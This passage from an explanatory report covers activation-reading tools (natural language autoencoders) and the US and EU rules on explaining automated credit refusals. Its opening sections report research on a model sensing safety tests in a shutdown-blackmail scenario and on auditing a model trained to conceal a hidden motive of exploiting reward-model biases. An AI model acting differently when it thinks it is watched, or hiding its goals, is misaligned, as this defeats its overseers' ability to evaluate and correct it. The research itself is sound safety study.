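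They also used NLAs to look for signs that the model was treating a safety test as a test. Such tests are less informative if a model behaves better when its input looks artificial. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript of this scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

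The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcripts in which at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations. In the destructive-coding test, the model's own output never mentioned an evaluation.

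There is no record of the true rate to compare these percentages with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. The count rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those it has when a prompt announces a test, and fell when they pushed them the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can detect this kind of awareness, but they don't claim that the percentages are accurate. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA count was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

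*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) accepts that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but points out that it could be the format of the questions or the artificial tone of the prompts, either of which would respond to the same changes in the same way. That seems right, and it limits the finding. A description that refers to an evaluation is evidence that the activation contains something typical of evaluations, but it isn't direct evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

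Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description's content is connected to what the model does next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house". In a similar experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the edit acts much like a new instruction in the prompt. On either reading, the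 experiments connect some of the description's content to the model's behaviour, which researchers have never done for most neuron labels.

### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can score an audit properly only if they know what it ought to find, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The Anthropic researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

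The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models, not just that it put chocolate in everything.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that linked the habit to reward-model bias.

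This is a clear improvement on the alternatives, but about six out of seven audits still failed. It also helped the auditors that the researchers had trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. An NLA for a later layer produced no references to reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

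The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and didn't help them find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents about the fake study, the NLA gave no benefit because they found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search all the training data mostly looked in the later stages, and they won more often with an NLA than without one.

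### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

During training, a description scores well if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is accurate. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a mortgage application" for every text about a car loan. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it would learn to turn that phrase into the activation for car loans, and the pair would get a high FVE even though the description was wrong every time.

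Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently of Anthropic. His model's descriptions were distinctive enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence of good descriptions.

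Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim in the Opus 4.6 descriptions with the text the model had been reading. By an independent reading of their results, the text supported 64% of claims about general themes, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about specific details. Many of the errors were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

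*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model judge split each description into separate claims and checked them against the source text. In a second test, a judge saw only the description and had to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates.

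| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Real continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly unsupported and still contain enough information to identify its source text almost every time. One source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description named him as Kristopher Ellis, then gave his last name as "Scott Gellell", then named him as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two end in "ell", like the real surname, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

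These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the network, because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the activation. For example, the references to Russian in the Opus 4.6 descriptions had no support in the user's message, yet they were the most valuable thing the NLA produced. But nobody could have known this from the descriptions alone, and most unsupported claims look much more like the invented names.

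More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that the problem got worse, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.96 between the FVE and a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing.

Lek and colleagues also cite an independent study of how much an NLA depends on the summaries it first learns from. The experimenters added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage. The main training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about a particular activation. False summaries were harder to remove. An NLA that started from deliberately false ones reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although fewer than 1% of its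 claims were plausible descriptions of the text. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. The study used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's usual number of documents, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models, but it shows that two NLAs can have almost the same FVE and differ greatly in accuracy.

Anthropic responds to these problems mostly with advice on how to read the descriptions. Its researchers look for themes and give little weight to individual details. They trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because they found that recurring claims were true more often. They also try to confirm anything important with another method. In defence of the training objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that deleting a true claim from a description worsens the reconstruction more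 than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify which individual claims are false. All of these checks use claims about the text, which a reader can verify, and the researchers concede that the results may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

### Attempts to reward accuracy

The obvious remedy is to reward true statements as well as good reconstruction. One independent experimenter tried this on Qwen3.6 27B, after finding that the source text did not support about 90% of the specific details in its descriptions. Reconstruction depended heavily on these details, since replacing names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the general topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The experimenter then added a reward for the share of names and numbers that also appear in the source text. Over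 800 training steps, that share rose from 0.12 to 0.42 and the FVE stayed at about 0.42.

This shows that an NLA can become more accurate about the text without losing its ability to reconstruct activations. But the reward depends only on whether a name appears somewhere in the text, so a description could still use the right name in a false claim. Lek and colleagues object more fundamentally to training on the source text because it would bias descriptions away from what the activation contains. A reward for matching the text might have taught the verbalizer to leave out "Russian" in the case where it mattered most.

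Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a blurred copy of the activation, and has to remove the blur. A description can then be rewarded for ruling out some of the activations that might have produced the blurred copy, even if it doesn't help to predict a single best answer. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still doesn't reward accuracy directly, and they accept that it may reward unsupported wording.

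Another option is to change the scorer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to the score from an independent one. An independent reconstructor wouldn't have learned that "a mortgage application" stands for a car loan, so it could expose such a private convention. The paper also judges faithfulness one claim at a time, checking whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. By design, this check doesn't cover whether the claim describes what the network does next.

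### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

Even a correct answer may not reveal anything about the target model's processing. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an explainer can recover some of that text and answer from it alone. If someone asked an explainer whether a model had predicted that a borrower would default, it might recover the phrase "missed two payments" and answer yes, regardless of what the model had computed. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes most tests of these explainers hard to interpret.

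Asking an oracle about something that isn't in the prompt can rule out the possibility that it is only recovering the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, then recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a name, so recovering the prompt would not help answer questions about that person. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% before oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. These scores are low, but they show that the oracles get some information from activations that isn't in the text. An earlier study using the same kind of test found no significant improvement over chance.

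Bauer and colleagues also tested this by giving an oracle activations for identical tokens that followed different passages. An explainer that only recovers those tokens would give the same answer each time, and their improved oracle did considerably better on this test. But a model they trained on the same tasks, with the full text in place of the activations, performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and warn against treating it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show that a particular activation contains certain information, but it would be no better at monitoring a model than a system that read the text.

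NLAs have some protection against plausible guesses because the verbalizer receives one activation and no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" invites such guesses. They also trained on texts longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions, so the verbalizer couldn't copy out the whole text, although it sometimes quoted parts of it. They concede that it could still make its own inferences from the activation and describe things that aren't in it.

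Independent testers examined Anthropic's open NLAs on school mathematics problems. The NLAs sometimes described steps that could have led to the target model's answer, but the testers could not rule out that the verbalizer had guessed those steps from the problem and the answer. The NLAs' descriptions were no better for rebuilding the activations than plausible descriptions invented from the problem and the answer. An explainer that guesses in this way has little advantage over one that sees only a loan applicant's file and the word "refused".

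## What the law requires lenders to explain

A US lender that sends a refused applicant a language model's guesses about why it refused them complies with the law only if the guesses are correct. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles refused applicants to the reasons and forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. Congress passed the Act in 1974 and widened it in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on how lenders should apply the regulation.

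### The adverse action notice

Lenders must explain adverse action, which includes refusing a loan and, in most cases, closing an account or cutting its limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The deadline is also 30 days after adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account, and 90 days after a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up.

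The notice must be in writing and include the decision, the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against discrimination and the name of the responsible federal agency. The lender can either give its specific reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she may have them if she asks within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. An applicant could therefore receive her reasons 120 days after completing her application. By then the lender may have retrained its network, so it would need to have kept the version that scored her.

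The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. A neural network produces only a score, so the reasons have to come from further analysis.

The rules most relevant to machine explanations are in the official commentary, which the CFPB also publishes separately as *Comment for 1002.9*. The stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

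These rules favour faithfulness over plausibility. A lender has to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. An explainer that replaced "age of automobile" with a more sensible-sounding reason would make the letter more convincing but would put the lender in breach of the regulation.

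The commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. A lawful notice could therefore consist of three or four short phrases. This is harmless for some factors, such as a delinquency, which everyone knows counts against an applicant. But an applicant who is told only "number of open accounts" may not know whether she has too many or too few, and could easily make the problem worse while trying to fix it.

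A language model can write a much fuller explanation than the law requires, but the lender may have to defend each additional statement. If the notice accurately gives the applicant's short credit history as a reason and the model adds an invented account of why it mattered, the lender has made the explanation partly false.

The reasons a lender must give also depend on which stage of the process led to the refusal. Suppose a network scores each applicant and a loan officer then reviews those who pass. If the network's score led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the applicant passed and the officer refused her, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed, even if the network used the same information. A faithful explanation of the network would then be the wrong one to send. If the applicant's score fell in a grey band between passing and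 failing and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but its commentary describes two acceptable ones. Both assume a scoring system that awards points for each factor. The lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

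Suppose a lender scored the applicant with the short credit history using this kind of points system, and 175 points were enough to pass. The numbers are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 40 | 65 | 15 | 40 |
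| Past delinquency | 35 | 55 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 40 | 45 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 110 | 180 | 220 | 70 | 110 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, her biggest shortfalls are in the length of her history and her past delinquency. Compared with all applicants, her biggest shortfall is in her card use, followed by the length of her history. A lender that gave two reasons could cite the delinquency or the card use, depending on which average it used, and the commentary allows either average. The choice would matter to her because she can pay down her cards but can't undo a missed payment.

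So even for a system simple enough to calculate by hand, the law doesn't determine a single correct list of reasons. The first comparison seems better suited to an applicant who wants to know why she wasn't approved. The second shows how she differs from the typical applicant, who may be far above the cut-off.

The choice is harder with a neural network, which doesn't assign points to individual factors. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how a lender would show this when the network has no points to compare. Lenders usually compute an attribution and use its numbers in place of points, which is lawful only if those numbers identify the factors that mattered to the decision.

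Shanklin and colleagues argue that the regulation's text and the legislation's purposes both require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model. They also argue that this requirement is incomplete, because two reasonable tests of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They apply the argument to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, and find that the legal setting justifies some of the bank's choices and leaves others open. The scorecard above supports their argument, since a lender and an auditor could each follow the commentary and still disagree about whether the notice should have mentioned the delinquency.

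### The credit bureau's score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes separate duties on a lender that relies on information from outside its own files and the application, typically a credit report. The lender must disclose that it used this information, name the credit bureau, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. It can list a fifth if the number of recent inquiries is a key factor, as it might be for this applicant.

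Lenders can combine the two disclosures in one letter, but one doesn't replace the other. If a lender denies someone credit because of delinquent debts on her credit report, it must give those debts as the reason. Telling her that it used a credit report isn't enough, and neither is listing the key factors behind the bureau's score.

An applicant may therefore receive two different lists, both accurate. High card use might have lowered the bureau's score the most, while the lender's own network gave more weight to her short credit history. If the bureau's score also comes from a neural network, as Equifax's Australian score does, there are two networks to explain. A language model that merged both lists into one paragraph could easily lose the distinction the two laws depend on.

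### What the CFPB said about complex algorithms, and then withdrew

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms, including machine learning, still had to give specific reasons and could not defend themselves by saying a model was too complicated to understand. CFPB circulars are published answers to legal questions, meant to guide the agencies that enforce the law. In a footnote, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It expected lenders to be able to validate the approximation, and warned that this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

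In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, on whether lenders using artificial intelligence could rely on the checklist in Regulation B's main sample notice. The checklist gives common reasons, such as an incomplete application or too few credit references. The CFPB concluded that a lender could not simply tick the closest items if they failed to identify the principal reasons specifically and accurately. In the press release, it gave the example of a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of data about her spending. "Purchasing history" would probably be too general a reason, and the lender would need to say more about the spending that counted against her.

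The example shows that explanations need more detail as the number of variables grows. A lender can usually use the traditional reasons for refusing credit if its network was trained on twenty entries from a credit report. But if the network was trained on thousands of card transactions, the lender may need reasons that aren't on any form. A language model's ability to write new descriptions would be most useful in these cases, but an applicant would also find it hardest to notice an invented description in them.

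The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and the rules they relied on still apply. A lender's reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors it scored, and an applicant can still sue under ECOA if the lender ignores these rules. The main loss is the footnote on post-hoc explanations, since neither the regulation nor its commentary mentions validating an approximation. No current CFPB guidance calls for this, though it is hard to see how a lender could know that its reasons were accurate without some such check.

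### Discrimination without intent

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for instance by requiring a higher score from women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended. A network that never receives an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact if it relies on variables that lower one racial group's scores more than another's.

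According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the test's removal, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". Under this test, a practice with a discriminatory effect could violate ECOA unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule that deleted the test. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency summarises the change as affirming that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

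The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists these three subjects and gives July 21, 2026 as the rule's effective date. Adverse action notices are not among them, so a lender must still give a refused applicant the same reasons as before, even though she has lost one possible ground for challenging them.

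A lender might give every refused applicant an accurate notice naming a factor that lowered their score, even though that factor excluded one group far more often than others. No single notice would show this pattern. Under the effects test, someone who found it across many applicants could use it to start building an ECOA claim, but under the new rule it would help only as evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

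A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026, on the data lenders report about small-business credit, dropped the requirement to report the reasons for denials. Businesses are still entitled to reasons, though larger ones must request them in writing. But regulators and researchers will not have a collection of those reasons to compare.

Two lawsuits could restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders are subject to it now. The two sides have until January 12, 2027 to file their arguments. In November, the CFPB told the judge that the challenge was largely a disagreement about policy (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Consumer Finance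 Monitor expects the loser to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it, according to The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Both cases challenge the three amendments, so neither puts the duty to give reasons at risk.

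Disparate impact liability still exists under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. Some states have their own standards. Illinois enacted one for credit decisions in 2026, according to an August newsletter from the law firm Ballard Spahr. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply to housing finance, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to overturn New Jersey's rules. According to Mondaq's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule*, its main argument is that they lack safeguards the Supreme Court requires, such as making the challenger identify the specific policy that caused the disparity. That safeguard would be awkward to apply to a neural network, whose "policy" is spread across all its parameters. Because of state laws, a national lender may have to keep testing for disparate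 impact whatever happens to the federal rule.

### Guidance for banks on their models

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands the models it relies on, including its credit models, because a bad model can cause losses. From 2011, the main document on this was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's new letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2.

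The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that independent experts challenge a model's design and test its results, and that the bank monitor the model as conditions change. The regulators accept that examining the theory behind a model may sometimes be impractical, and suggest alternatives such as measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code.

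The document sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The document does not cover the many lenders that are not banks.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, but not other AI models. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores applicants. It probably also covers a program that calculates attributions, since its definition of a model includes complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. It does not cover a language model that turns those attributions into written reasons for the score.

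Banks are still supposed to apply their own suitable controls to tools the guidance doesn't cover. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the regulators also planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI. Until they issue something more specific, the clearest federal constraint on a language model that writes adverse action notices is Regulation B's requirement that the reasons be accurate.

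### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, attributes the change to concern about the burden on business, heavy pressure from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. The new law drops the old law's requirement for detailed impact assessments (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, 2026). It relies mainly on telling people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them.

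The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, which expressly cover the work of loan servicers and debt collectors. National Law Review (2026) summarises the rules from their point of view. After an adverse decision, a company has 30 days to give the consumer further disclosures. She can ask to see the personal data used in the decision and have errors corrected. She can also ask for a person to review and reconsider the decision, but only as far as this is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses because of cost or difficulty must support its refusal with specific evidence.

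A lender may make the disclosures in its ECOA and FCRA notices if those notices also meet the state's requirements. For a refused applicant, the state law therefore mainly adds the chance of a human review and a right to correct data, including data outside her credit report. She can't enforce either in court. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and many industries are exempt, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* from EPIC, a privacy organisation that wanted stronger rules.

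Even the attorney general can't act yet. xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. xAI and the state then jointly asked the court to halt enforcement, which it did on April 27, 2026. The halt lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that xAI will not file this request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules for the old law or any successor. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the 28 days as a deadline in one place and a waiting period in another. Either way, the court will need time to decide, so enforcement probably won't begin on January 1. An earlier article in National Law Review (2026) suggests that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it dropped the algorithmic discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit.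 The November summary still treats the order as restricting enforcement of the new law.

### The European Union

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. A company may make them only in certain cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

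For years it was unclear whether this applied to a credit bureau that supplied a score and left the decision to a lender. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were concerned that otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

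A second case, C-203/22, settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On February 27, 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

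The Court's standard requires more than a US notice in one respect and something different in another. "Share of card limits in use" might be a sufficient reason under Regulation B, but on its own it hardly explains a procedure. Telling the applicant that she would have passed if she had been using 40% of her limits instead of 90% comes much closer to what the Court suggested. It also gives her recourse, meaning a change she could make to turn the refusal into an approval. But it doesn't show that card use was a principal reason under US law. Several changes might each have got her approved, and the one the lender mentions may not involve the factor that lowered her score most.

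A new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 20, 2026, adds rights against the lender itself. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of her personal data, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the decision. If the lender rejects her, it must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has a right to a human assessment. These rights are broader than those in Article 22 because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on each score. Each country implements the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary.

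The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on such a system has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little to the new directive for ordinary consumer loans but could matter more for mortgages.

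The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it is unclear how far an applicant can rely on it before that date. The delay matters most to auditors, who would use the logs and documentation to check a lender's explanation against the model that made the decision.

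### Who is owed what

| Rule | What a person is owed | Faithful or understandable reason | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons for adverse action, or notice of the right to ask for them, usually within 30 days | Faithful: reasons must be specific and accurate, but the lender need not say how a factor counted | No |
| FCRA (US) | The source of outside information and, if the lender used a credit score, the score and its key factors | Faithful to the credit score, which may not explain the lender's decision | No, but she can dispute errors in her report |
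| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Nothing; the guidance is for the bank's own control of its models | Neither | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold | Notice of automated technology, disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision, and access to and correction of data | Mainly disclosure; federal notices can serve if they meet the state's requirements | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
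| GDPR, after the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings (EU) | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Both | Yes, for solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive, from November 20, 2026 (EU) | On request, an explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing | Understandable; faithfulness is implied | Yes |
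| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The role of the high-risk system and the main elements of the decision, where no other EU law grants this | Understandable; faithfulness is implied | Not under this article |

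## Dividing a credit decision among its inputs

An attribution splits the gap between two scores, the refused applicant's and somebody else's, among the entries in her file. The other person is the reference applicant, who may be a real borrower or an invented one. For some models the split is simple subtraction. In logistic regression, for example, each input variable's contribution is

contribution = b(x − r)

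where b is the variable's weight, x is the refused applicant's value and r is the reference applicant's. The score here is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. A probability of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2 and a probability of 50% to log-odds of 0, so higher log-odds are worse for the applicant.

In a neural network, the effect of one entry can depend on another. Shanklin and colleagues give an example using the four problems of the applicant with the short credit history. A short history and high card use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Her log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than those of a reference applicant with none of these problems. The delinquency and the inquiries account for 5.5 of that, but subtraction doesn't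 show how to divide the other 4 between her history and her card use.

### Shapley values

The most common method of dividing a credit score among its inputs comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for sharing a game's winnings among players who won them together. To apply it to a credit score, an analyst starts with the reference applicant's file and replaces its entries one at a time with the refused applicant's, recording how much the log-odds change at each step. An entry's Shapley value is the average change in log-odds from replacing that entry, taken over every possible order of replacement.

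In the example, the penalty of 4 appears when the second of the two interacting entries goes into the file. Her history follows her card use in half of the orders, so its change is 4 in those orders and 0 in the rest, for an average of 2. Card use also gets 2. The delinquency gets 3 and the inquiries get 2.5, because their effects are the same in every order.

The general formula groups together all the orders in which the same entries come first:

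φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here φₖ is the Shapley value of entry k, and K is the number of entries. The sum runs over every set S of entries that doesn't include k, and |S| is the number of entries in S. The term v(S) is the score of a file that takes the entries in S from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before k. For her credit history, only the four sets that include card use contribute to the sum. Their weights are 2/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 6/24, which add up to one half, so the Shapley value of her credit history is half of 4, or 2.

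Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two scores. Replacing the inputs in any order moves the score from the reference applicant's to the refused applicant's, so the changes add up to the whole gap, and so do their averages across orders. In the example, 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The method appeals to lenders because it leaves no part of the gap unexplained.

### Filling in the missing entries

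A network needs a value for every input, so the calculation has to fill in each entry that isn't in S. Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, uses the values of one reference applicant, as in the example. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 and which is now much more widely used, averages over many people instead. In its original definition, v(S) is the average score of people who share the refused applicant's values for the entries in S. Computing this exactly takes too long for most models, so software approximates it, often by taking the missing values from other people's files, whether or not they are consistent with the entries in S.

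Mixing files in this way can produce applicants who could not exist. Suppose a network receives the number of accounts that were ever 30 days late and the number ever 60 days late. An account can't be 60 days late without first being 30 days late. But some orders of replacement give the reference applicant the refused applicant's 60-day count before her 30-day count, which produces a file with two accounts 60 days late and none 30 days late. No such file appeared in the training data, so the network's score for it may be meaningless, but that score still counts towards the average.

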